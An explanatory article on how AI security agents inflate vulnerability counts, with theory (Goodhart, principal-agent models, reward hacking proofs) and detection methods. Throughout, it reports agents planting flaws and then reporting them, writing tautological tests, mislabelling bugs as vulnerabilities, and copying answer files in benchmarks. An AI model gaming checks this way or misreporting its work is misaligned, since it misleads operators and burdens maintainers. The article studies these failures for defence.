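# How AI security agents game counts of vulnerabilities found, and how to detect it

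## What do security agents count, and what is the count meant to stand for?

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker cross a boundary the software should enforce, such as by reading another user's files or running commands on someone else's machine. People have long searched for such flaws by reading code and by running fuzzers, which are programs that feed a target millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. AI models now do much of this work. A security agent is an AI model with tools (a command line, a debugger, a copy of the target) that searches for, proves or repairs flaws over many steps without being instructed at each one. A session is one run of an agent on a target with a fixed budget of time or computation, and the obvious way to judge a session is to count the flaws it found.

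The reported count is the number of findings that the agent, or the operator who runs it, claims. People use it as a proxy for what most of them want, which is software that is harder to break into.

### What happens in a session

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple set-up at the AI company Anthropic. They start a container, a sealed environment with no internet access, that holds the target program and its source code. They then give the model a paragraph that essentially asks it to find a security vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats. It finishes by either answering that no bug exists or writing a report that includes steps to reproduce the flaw and a proof of concept, which is an input or program that demonstrates the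 vulnerability when run.

To spread out the search, the team first has the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Many agents then work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-ranked files. Finally, the team gives each report to another agent and asks whether it is real and interesting.

A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, so most runs found nothing new. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. An honest session usually finds nothing, which matters when an operator rewards sessions for what they return.

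Larger systems divide the labour. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes the system that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs on its own code. Some agents map the target, and others, called Hunters, each attack it looking for one class of flaw. Validators then try to disprove the Hunters' findings. A validator is any procedure, carried out by code, a model or a person, that decides whether to accept a finding. Cloudflare's validators cannot file findings of their own, and a different model then judges the findings that survive.

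### One flaw, from candidate to installed fix

In an invented example, a library that other programs use to open pictures reads the width and height at the start of each file. To work out how much memory to reserve, it multiplies width by height by four, since each pixel takes four bytes. It stores the result in a 32-bit number, which can hold at most 4,294,967,295. A picture 65,536 pixels wide and 16,385 high needs 4,295,229,440 bytes, so the number wraps round to 262,144, which is only enough for one row of pixels. From the second row on, the library overwrites memory that belongs to something else, and an attacker who crafts the file carefully may be able to take control of the program.

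An agent's session on this library ends with five candidates. A candidate is anything an agent reports as a possible vulnerability, before any check. The five are the multiplication flaw, a crash in the thumbnail function, a missing length check, a crash when a programmer passes the library a null pointer, and a flaw in the code for colour tables.

For a proof of concept, the agent writes a small file with the dimensions that should trigger the bug and opens it in a copy of the library built with a sanitizer. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* (Yan) explains that a sanitizer adds a check to every memory access and forces a crash when one goes out of bounds. This makes memory flaws easier to confirm than other flaws. Carlini and colleagues had earlier reported 112 bugs of this kind to the makers of Firefox, and every one turned out to be real. In the invented session, four of the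 five candidates cause a crash. The fifth, the missing length check, does not, because the function that calls this code has already checked the length.

The next step is triage, which means sorting findings into real, false, duplicate and unimportant, and rating their severity. The triager sees that the thumbnail function crashes because of the same multiplication and merges the two findings, since one fix will cure both. Cloudflare found triage hard enough to need dedicated agents. The three distinct findings then go to the library's maintainer, who receives reports and releases fixes.

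The maintainer accepts one. Somebody else had privately reported the colour-table flaw three weeks earlier, which the triager could not have known. The empty-pointer crash is a bug, but whoever can pass that pointer already controls the program, so no attacker crosses a boundary. Such verdicts are common. According to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide to security advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, around 95% of reports to Lodash, a JavaScript library, are closed, and many of those came with a proof of concept that runs. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, similarly complains that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context, drawing on experience with curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations.

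The maintainer then writes a patch and may request a CVE record, an entry with a unique identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The patch protects users only after it is released and they install it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research into "backport gaps", where a fix exists on a project's main branch but not in a released version.

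Someone could stop and count at any point along this route.

| Where the count falls | Invented session | What the number establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 5 | The agent suspects a flaw |
| Working proofs of concept | 4 | Something breaks when the input runs |
| Distinct findings after triage | 3 | A checker reproduced the fault and knows of no duplicate |
| Reports to the maintainer | 3 | A message arrived |
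| Accepted by the maintainer | 1 | The person responsible agrees that it is a new vulnerability |
| Patches | 1 | Corrected code exists |
| Releases with the fix | 1 | Users can get the corrected code |
| Installed fixes | 0 on release day | Nobody is safer yet |

Rates shift in the same way. A confirmed finding is one that a check independent of the agent has accepted as real, and the confirmation rate is confirmed findings divided by findings checked. The glossary to Anthropic's public dashboard of disclosed flaws (2026) counts both duplicates and bugs that a maintainer will not fix as true positives. By that rule, the triager in the example confirmed four findings out of four, or 100%, while the maintainer confirmed one out of three. Neither figure is wrong, but a confirmation rate means little unless the reader knows who did the checking. Neither rate measures recall, the share of the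 vulnerabilities present that the agent found, because the library may hold ten more that the agent missed.

Counts from real projects shrink in the same way. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that GitHub ran with its owner, Microsoft. AI models produced thousands of raw findings, and checking reduced these to 99 reports, which went privately to the maintainers of six open-source projects. According to a Chinese-language news report, *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026), maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws by 15 November and shipped 14 of the fixes in official releases. Someone could honestly cite any of these four numbers as the pilot's count.

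### Why people count findings anyway

Security agents are meant to reduce the number of exploitable flaws in deployed software. Nobody can measure that number directly, because doing so would require a list of the remaining flaws, which does not exist, and a record of which machines run which version. The best available evidence is a verified outcome, a result established outside the agent's control, such as a maintainer's acceptance or a released fix, but these outcomes arrive late. On the dashboard, Anthropic (2026) calls true positives only "one proxy for impact" and describes patches as a more reliable proxy that lags.

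A count is available as soon as the session ends, and it allows comparison, especially in benchmarks, where every agent gets the same tasks and a program grades the results. CyberGym, for example, has 1,507 tasks, each of which is to reproduce a known vulnerability. According to Yan, an agent passes a task if its proof of concept crashes the old version of the software but not the repaired one. Each agent's score is a single percentage, so agents are easy to rank. GeekWire's *Microsoft's multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* reports scores of 88.45% for Microsoft's system and 83.1% for Anthropic's model.

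Counts are cheap for whoever produces them, but reviewing the findings is expensive. Stenberg quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. Reviewing them would cost $128,000, assuming an engineer spent half an hour on each. That is about nine cents to produce a finding and $36 to review it. The half-hour assumption is probably too low, since Stenberg says a curl report takes hours to days of work.

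Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, and theorists have since distinguished several mechanisms behind the effect. A count of findings might track security fairly well until something depends on the count, and less well afterwards.

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what its designers wanted to reward. Researchers also call it reward hacking, especially when it arises in training. For example, an agent that plants a flaw in a program and then reports it raises its count without making anyone safer.

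### Four reasons a count goes up

Suppose the agent that searched the picture library starts returning fifteen findings per session instead of five. The operator cannot tell why from the number alone.

A counted finding may be the result of gaming. Cloudflare found that an agent would edit the source code so that its own exploit worked, then report the bug it had created. Agents also wrote tests that proved a tautology, such as that a function for running commands runs commands. Findings like these pass any check that tests only whether the proof of concept runs.

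"Gaming" here describes an agent's behaviour under a measure and implies nothing about whether the agent intended to cheat or knew better. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly says of cheating in AI evaluations that a solution that violates the evaluator's intent spoils the measurement, whatever the model understood. NIST treats a model's willingness to break the spirit of its instructions as a separate and important question.

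An agent can produce the same fifteen findings through honest error, such as misreading a length check or mistaking a harmless crash for a dangerous one. People make such errors too. Three totals on Anthropic's dashboard were lower in November 2026 than in October, mainly because staff had discovered that many reported findings were duplicates of one another. The earlier totals were too high, although no agent had gamed them.

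A workable way to tell gaming from error without relying on intent is to check whether the behaviour changes when findings are scored. If an agent misreads length checks more often when each finding earns a point, it is gaming the count, but if it misreads them equally often with or without scoring, it is making mistakes. The test can miss a gaming habit learned in training, because the agent may show it even when findings aren't scored.

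Cloudflare deliberately tunes its Hunters to over-report, because subtle weaknesses can sometimes combine into a serious attack, and relies on later stages to discard most of the noise. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* offers open-source projects a fast track in which they choose to receive reports that no human has reviewed. Neither practice is deceptive as long as nobody presents unconfirmed candidates as confirmed vulnerabilities.

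A higher count may also mean that the agent has improved. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' success rate on CyberGym rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Stenberg describes a similar change in the reports sent to curl. The project stopped paying bounties at the start of February 2026, worn down by submissions that described functions and crashes that did not exist. Reports later came back in large volumes, but their quality was high.

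An agent can also find real vulnerabilities that go unfixed. A maintainer of Netty, one of the six projects in the GitHub pilot, told the pilot's organisers that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time. A high count with few fixes may therefore reflect only a lack of volunteer time.

### Where a count exerts pressure

For a count to change behaviour, something has to depend on it. With security agents this happens in four places.

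The count can serve as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If each finding that a validator accepts is rewarded, training reinforces whatever behaviour gets findings accepted, including behaviour that gets invalid findings accepted by mistake. This can happen even if the agent has no information about the count.

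The goal in the prompt takes effect later, during the session. An instruction to find as many vulnerabilities as possible makes an empty report look like failure. Carlini and colleagues instead asked for a vulnerability and allowed "no bug" as an answer. How much the wording matters has to be tested, but any operator can apply this pressure without changing the model.

The effect of choosing among agents or prompts by count is easier to overlook. Suppose one prompt yields ten findings, eight of them real, and another yields twenty-five, seven of them real. An operator who keeps the prompt with more findings will keep the worse one. After several rounds, the remaining prompts will be ones that produce many false findings, even though no agent responded to the count. Cloudflare instead adjusted its early prompts until they surfaced real bugs, which requires someone to judge which findings are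 real.

Finally, operators use the count in their own publicity and budgeting. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) led with "more than 500" high-severity flaws, a figure Anthropic had shared first with Axios. Microsoft put its benchmark rank in the headline of *Defense at AI speed* (2026). In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck asks whether Anthropic's launch claims were a marketing campaign, though VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has its own stake in the argument. Cloudflare budgets per code repository so that it can spend on the ones that are yielding finds. That is sensible if the finds are confirmed, but if they are raw candidates, the money goes to the repositories where the agents report the most candidates, real or not.

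This pressure is on people, and it mostly affects which stage's count they choose to quote. An announcement about the picture library could accurately report either five potential vulnerabilities or one new vulnerability.

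## Why does maximising a count of findings pull an agent away from security?

Suppose an agent has ten hours to search a large program. It can skim the code and file 50 shallow reports, of which 10% describe real flaws worth one unit of security each. Or it can run two deep investigations, each with a 60% chance of proving a serious flaw worth ten units.

| Average result of ten hours | Shallow plan | Deep plan |
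|---|---|---|
| Reports | 50 | 2 |
| Real findings | 5 | 1.2 |
| Value | 5 | 12 |

If the operator counts reports, the shallow plan leads by 25 to 1. If the operator checks every report and counts only the real ones, the shallow plan still leads by about four to one, although the deep plan is worth more than twice as much. The agent doesn't have to fake anything to get this result, since all five shallow findings are real.

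### Effort moves to what the operator measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out the general problem for human employees. They argue that many employers pay a fixed wage, even when they could measure output and pay for it, because most jobs contain several tasks and paying for one draws attention away from the others. They cite the dispute over paying teachers by test scores, where critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test.

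In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between t₁, which the employer can measure, and t₂, which the employer cannot. The effort costs the worker C(t₁, t₂) and brings the employer B(t₁, t₂). The employer observes t₁ plus some noise and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α per unit observed. The worker adds effort to the measured task until the next unit costs as much as it earns. Given that response, the rate that leaves the two of them best off together is

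α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, and the C terms with double subscripts describe how the cost of effort changes as effort grows. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort leaves the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. The numerator is therefore the gain from doing more measured work minus the loss from doing less unmeasured work. The denominator lowers the rate when the measurement is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r).

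In the ten-hour example, an hour of shallow work is worth 0.5 units and an hour of deep work 1.2. Suppose the operator can measure shallow work perfectly and deep work not at all, and that each hour added to one is taken from the other. The denominator is then 1 and the best rate is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, so the operator should penalise the agent for shallow findings. The agent could avoid the penalty by withholding reports, which leaves zero as the best workable rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise conclude that it can be best to offer no reward for a useful activity, even with a perfectly reliable measure of it.

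Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus, and a fixed wage works only if that is true. The equivalent for a security agent is to give it instructions without scoring it by its findings. That seems workable for a model that already follows instructions, but it is no use in reinforcement learning, because a constant reward doesn't distinguish better behaviour from worse.

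*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the model to AI, using the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, whose designer overlooks a second task, not harming anyone in the break room. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) proved a version for AI agents with a limited budget of effort. If the evaluation covers only some dimensions of quality, the agent underinvests in the rest. The size of the effect depends on λ, a number between 0 and 1 for how far the score, rather than the designer's real aim, drives the agent's behaviour. A researcher can estimate λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation, and the same comparison separates gaming from honest error.

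Their weighting gives a rough estimate of how much verification helps. Suppose the ten-hour agent maximises λ times its count plus (1 − λ) times the true value. It switches to the shallow plan once λ passes 0.13 if the operator counts raw reports, or 0.65 if the operator counts only verified findings. Verification therefore lets the agent give the count much more weight before it switches, but an agent that mostly follows the count will still choose the shallow plan.

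### Picking the prompt with the highest count

Luck can also mislead an operator who keeps whichever prompt returns the most findings. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts from the simplest model of such a choice, in which the measured score M is the true value G plus random noise.

Let G vary between prompts around an average μ with variance τ², and let the noise be independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Both follow a normal distribution. To estimate G from M, look for the number b that makes G − bM uncorrelated with M. The covariance of G and M is τ² and the variance of M is τ² + σ², so b = τ²/(τ² + σ²). For these variables, no correlation means independence. Learning M therefore reveals nothing about G − bM, whose expected value stays at μ − bμ. It follows that

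E[G | M = m] = μ + b(m − μ), where b = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Since b is below 1, the best estimate of the true value is always closer to the average than the score is, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

Suppose the prompts yield 10 real findings per batch of sessions on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between prompts, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 4. Then b is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2. The prompt with the highest count out of 20 will show about 18.3 findings, but its true yield will be about 11.7. With 100 prompts, the highest count rises to 21.2, but that prompt's true yield rises only to 12.2. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with describing this "optimizer's curse" in 2006, in which the estimated value of the selected option is too high on average.

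The operator would do better to test fewer prompts on more batches each. Averaging four batches for each of 20 prompts cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises b to 0.5. The winning prompt's true yield is then about 12.6, and the test uses 80 batches instead of 100.

Repeating the test removes only random error, though. If one prompt leads the agent to report the same flaw under several names, that prompt's count will be too high in every batch. As *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out, when the options have different biases, the winner is chosen partly for its bias.

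The errors may also be far from normally distributed. A prompt that happens to produce a trick for getting past the validator might return 500 findings where the others return 15. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model with different kinds of error. With normal errors, Goodhart's law is weak. The operator gets less value than the score suggests, but higher scores still tend to mean higher value. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme true values, the correlation between score and value turns negative among the top scores. An operator would then do better to avoid the very highest counts.

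### Rare flaws and an accurate judge

Most places in a program contain no vulnerability, so even an accurate agent will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 places where a flaw could be, and 10 of them contain one. An agent judges each place correctly 99% of the time, whether or not it contains a flaw. On average, it finds 9.9 of the 10 real flaws, but it also flags 1% of the 9,990 places without a flaw. That adds about 100 false findings, so only about 9% of its findings are real.

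In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk on the work of the security company XBOW, Dolan-Gavitt makes the argument using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive on a 99% accurate test has about a 1% chance of having the disease.

These false findings are honest errors that would occur even if nobody counted findings. A raw count makes the problem worse because it rewards agents for being less careful. If an agent wrongly flags 5% of the sound places instead of 1%, its findings rise from about 110 to about 510, but still only ten are real. Anyone who trains or selects agents on that count will favour the less careful agent.

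For 90% of the findings to be real, the agent could wrongly flag only about one in 9,000 sound places. A second check that is also 99% accurate would achieve this by cutting the false findings from 100 to one, but only if its mistakes are independent of the agent's. Two copies of the same model may well misread the same code in the same way. XBOW uses ordinary code to check the agents' evidence, although Dolan-Gavitt reports that agents got past some of the weaker checks.

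### When can an agent game a proxy at all?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They compare policies, which are complete rules for how an agent behaves. Write J₁ for the true reward that a policy earns on average and J₂ for its proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

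J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π′ to π improves the score and makes the real outcome worse.

Their example is a cleaning robot. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 2. A proxy that counts clean rooms is then unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen but is worth less (2.5). Similarly, a count of verified findings is safe only if any set of findings is worth at least as much as any smaller set. That condition fails if one critical flaw is worth ten minor ones.

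The robot chooses from a short list of plans, and Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite list of policies, provided the policies don't all behave identically. The conditions are much stricter for an agent that can randomise and adjust its probabilities by small amounts. If the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, if it has volume), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

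The proof relies on average reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. We can then picture policies as points in a space and each reward function as a direction of improvement. If the directions of two reward functions differ, some small step increases one reward and decreases the other. Any set of policies with volume has room for that step. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't rule it out, because that set has volume too. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

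Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. A single bad pair of policies is enough to meet their definition, and an agent may never come across it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement for an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a later definition, which starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. Under this definition, the proxy is hackable only if maximising it leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves.

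The verified count fails even this milder test. A reference agent that splits its ten hours evenly between shallow and deep work produces 2.5 + 6 = 8.5 units of value. Among its reports, real findings are worth more than false ones, so the verified count looks like a reasonable proxy for value. However, an agent that maximises that count produces only 5 units.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal. Picking a prompt because luck gave it the highest count is an example of the regressional type. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this type the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule (here, the shrinkage formula) corrects for it. The extremal type is harder to anticipate. An operator may have learned from sessions with 5 to 15 findings that more is better, but that experience is a poor guide to a session with 500. In the causal type, the operator acts directly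 on the measure, for example by requiring a separate report for every crash, which raises the count without changing the underlying flaws.

The adversarial type involves an agent whose goals differ from the operator's. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Cloudflare's agents did something similar when they reported bugs they had planted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this type out because the models it studied were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that its results might not hold once models became capable of them.

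### Does more training produce more gaming?

If the theory is right, more optimisation against a weak check should produce more gaming. Several experiments from 2026 are relevant, but they used logic puzzles and programming tasks, and none involved training a security agent on a count of vulnerabilities.

The cleanest test is in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), where models were given puzzles about eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule, such as that trains with a red car go east. A weak checker tested only whether the answer classified the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing them one by one. A strict checker renamed the trains first, so a list failed but a general rule still passed. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, changing only which checker supplied the reward. Under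 the weak checker, the model's scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the weak score kept climbing while the strict score levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10. Under the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero.

Both copies had the same amount of reinforcement learning, so the weak check caused the difference. The delay until step 250 suggests that the amount of training also matters. Finished models provide weaker evidence for this. Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, took no shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, while Olmo 3.1, which had longer reinforcement learning, took 13. Shortcuts also increased with reasoning effort at the time of use. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini took none at low effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. These results all come from one kind of puzzle, and Helff and colleagues don't know whether larger models would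 behave the same way in training.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models on longer jobs, such as searching logs or building a data pipeline, in workspaces containing shortcuts of the kind real test set-ups often leave open. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because they share a base model but differ in their later training, which for R1-Zero was mostly reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts 0.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of tasks.

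This comparison is observational, as Thaman acknowledges, since the two models' later training differed in more than one respect. Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were trained with some and took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. When Thaman made the honest route longer and left the shortcuts unchanged, all 13 models took shortcuts more often. The rates for those two rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, though increases that small could be chance for any single model. Newer models have since replaced all 13, but the pattern matters for security work, where proving a deep flaw takes longer than filing a shallow report.

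The more recent training experiments agree that a gameable reward teaches gaming:

- Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained an open OpenAI model on coding tasks with tests that it could cheat. They then gave it new tasks that it could pass only by cheating or special-casing. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Copies that had first learned a rule against gaming evaluations still learned to cheat.
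- Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models for 500 steps against a test program with known loopholes. In all four, the pass rate on that program rose above the pass rate on a strict one.
- *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes agents that looked up the published fix for a bug they were supposed to repair, and warns that training can reinforce this.

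Instructions seem to do little to prevent reward hacking. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents as reward hacking, and prompts that stressed valid work lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

Searching through many attempts also pushes an agent towards the measured score, even without training. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined the features. Nearly all agents did well on the visible tests, but longer searches didn't close the gap between visible and hidden scores. For OpenAI's Codex, the gap was widest when the search kept whichever version had the best visible score, though another agent, OpenCode, didn't show this pattern.

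Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. A program whose features work separately but fail when combined may just be badly written. The weakest models had the largest gaps, which is what we would expect if much of the gap were honest error. But some cases were clearly gaming, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

### Would a good enough check remove the problem?

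Better checks are the right remedy for findings that are false or planted. The experiments also partly support the view that the problem is weak checks, and that an operator with a good check can safely reward a count. In Helff and colleagues' experiments, the strict checker kept the gap near zero. When Thaman restricted access to files and protected the grading process, among other changes, shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as before (82.8% against 83.2%).

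They don't help in the ten-hour example, because the operator had already verified every finding that counted. The operator also needs to know how much each finding matters and which parts of the program nobody has examined. Holmstrom and Milgrom could recommend no reward at all, even with a perfect measure of one task, because the other task would still be unmeasured.

Wang and Huang accept that their result fails if the evaluation covers every dimension of quality. They think this is possible in formal verification, where a mathematical proof shows that a program meets its specification, but unrealistic for AI in general. They also reject using a single judge to give the whole session one overall score, because one score carries only one dimension of information. This objection is too strong. In their own model, the designer's aim is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities,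 and an agent rewarded with exactly that number would have no reason to neglect any of them. A single score would therefore be enough if someone could measure that sum.

In the ten-hour example, the deep plan scores higher than the shallow one as long as a verified serious finding earns more than about 4.2 times as many points as a minor one. The true ratio is ten, so the operator could underrate serious flaws by half and still steer the agent correctly. This margin doesn't help if the agent assigns the severity ratings, because it can label its five shallow findings as serious and score 50 points, against 12 for the deep plan.

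## In what ways can the count rise while security does not?

A count of findings can rise for many reasons that have little to do with security, from descriptions of code that does not exist to real flaws that were easy to find. These need different checks. Running the proof of concept exposes an invented flaw, for example, but does not reveal that a real flaw has been listed six times.

### Flaws that do not exist

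In the last week of July 2026, dozens of new CVE records appeared for SQLite, a database engine that runs inside many other programs. Security analysts emailed its lead developer, Hipp, about them, and he warned users in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that none of the records in a random sample were valid.

In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, Berger (2026) of the software security company JFrog examined six of the records. Berger compared each description with the source code of the version it named, compiled SQLite with a sanitizer and ran the supplied proofs of concept, none of which caused a crash. Two records cited functions that did not exist until later versions. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines. A fourth listed 3.51.3 as the fixed version, although the relevant file had not changed since 3.51.2. All six came from a GitHub account that had published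 55 advisories, and JFrog's wider audit judged 54 of them to be complete fabrications. The remaining advisory described a real bug, but nobody had verified its details.

The records became official because nobody who handled them had to reproduce the flaws. Anyone can submit a vulnerability through a public form at MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE catalogue. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explains that MITRE and most others who assign CVE identifiers for other people's software work on an "honor system", often because they lack the money or equipment to test a claim. According to Hipp, MITRE didn't contact SQLite's developers either. Records then go to the National Vulnerability Database, where NIST's analysts used to examine each one. Berger says they stopped doing so in depth in February 2024, when there were too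 many reports for the staff to handle. Three of the six fictional flaws were rated "critical", and the Linux company Red Hat at first gave one of them 10 out of 10. MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, after complaints from several sources.

Who filed the records, and why, is unknown, and there is no evidence that an agent was gaming a count on its own. Berger believes an AI model wrote them, partly because an AI-text detector flagged them, which is weak evidence. The references to missing code are stronger evidence, since models are known for that mistake. But a person may have passed on a model's errors without checking them, or may have wanted a long list of CVE credits and not cared whether the flaws were real.

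False reports can arise without anyone planning them. Little CMS's *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026) describes how the maintainer of this colour-management library set a trap by adding the comment "This can potentially be an overflow" above code that was safe because another part of the program had already checked the data. Within days, people were reporting a "high importance vulnerability" without steps to reproduce it. Their reports were based on the comment, not the code. Most likely, the tools made a mistake and their users chose not to check the results.

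### Proofs that run but prove nothing

Requiring a working proof of concept for every finding would have stopped all six records that Berger tested, but agents can game that rule too. An agent that can edit the picture library's source could delete the check that made one of its candidates harmless, rebuild the library and produce a crash.

Cloudflare caught its agents editing code in this way. Such edits can be detected by comparing the code the agent tested with the code people use, or by running the proof on a clean copy, where it fails. Cloudflare therefore requires a proof that works on the original code. An agent that plants a flaw to meet a demand for exploits is gaming that demand. But some cases could be accidents, since agents also edit code for ordinary reasons, such as getting it to compile, and can lose track of which copy they are testing. Cloudflare gives no figures on how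 often its agents tested edited code, or on whether they did so less when nobody was scoring findings.

Running the test on a clean copy doesn't expose the tautological tests Cloudflare describes, because a test that a command-running function runs commands passes on any copy. Reviewers can recognize such a test because it calls the dangerous function directly, while a real attacker would have to reach it through a part of the program that accepts outside input. The agent may have been gaming the requirement for a test or may have mistaken a powerful feature for a flaw, and Cloudflare's description fits either explanation.

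In other cases the exploit runs on unmodified code but doesn't let the attacker do anything new. Cloudflare's example is a report that a user with permission to write to a database can write to the database. To catch this, the checker has to compare what the attacker could do before the exploit with what the attacker can do after it. If there is no difference, the exploit hasn't crossed a security boundary. Cloudflare makes its agents name the attacker and the boundary before they can file a finding.

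People often report ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities by honest mistake, even when no scoring system rewards it. According to *Documentation*, a May 2026 patch to the Linux kernel's guidance for people who report bugs, most bugs sent to the kernel's security team are ordinary ones. It attributes this to reporters' ignorance of the kernel's threat model, which defines the attackers the project defends against and what they can already do. Stenberg likewise judged 36 of 45 AI-generated findings for curl to be plain bugs. That is 80%, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Only 11% of the 45 were vulnerabilities. The fix proposed in one finding would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg thought the batch was of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Training that rewards the word "vulnerability" might make a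 tool this eager, but poor judgement could also explain the curl results.

### One flaw, many findings

Repeated counting was a problem in fuzzing long before AI agents. A fuzzer can produce thousands of crashing inputs from one bug, so most researchers use a program to remove repeats and count only "unique" crashes. The popular fuzzer AFL, for instance, treats a crash as unique if the run takes a path between two blocks of code that no earlier crash took, or misses one that all earlier crashes took.

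Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, tested how well such rules work. They fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small programming tool, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's rule classed as unique. They then built 812 later versions, one for each relevant change developers had made to the code over the following years, and ran every input on every version. When an input stopped causing a crash, they attributed it to the bug that version had fixed. They also read the changes to make sure that each fix dealt with a single bug. Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs, so AFL's rule overstated the number of bugs by a factor of more than 6,000.

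Another common method compares call stacks, which list the function a program was running when it crashed, the function that called it, and so on. If two crashes share the few most recent functions, the method counts them as one bug. This worked much better on cxxfilt, but it still produced 595 findings from nine bugs, about 66 per bug.

For example, suppose the picture library crashes in a function called write_pixel, which decode_row calls, and both open_picture and make_thumbnail call decode_row. Comparing the last three functions will count this one flaw as two. Comparing only the last two would count it once, but would also merge it with any unrelated bug that crashes at the same place. Klees and colleagues found both kinds of mistake. One of the nine bugs showed up in only two inputs, and both had the same recent calls as crashes from other bugs, so the method would have discarded that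 bug as a duplicate. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes the same two mistakes in tests of fuzzers for firmware, the software built into devices.

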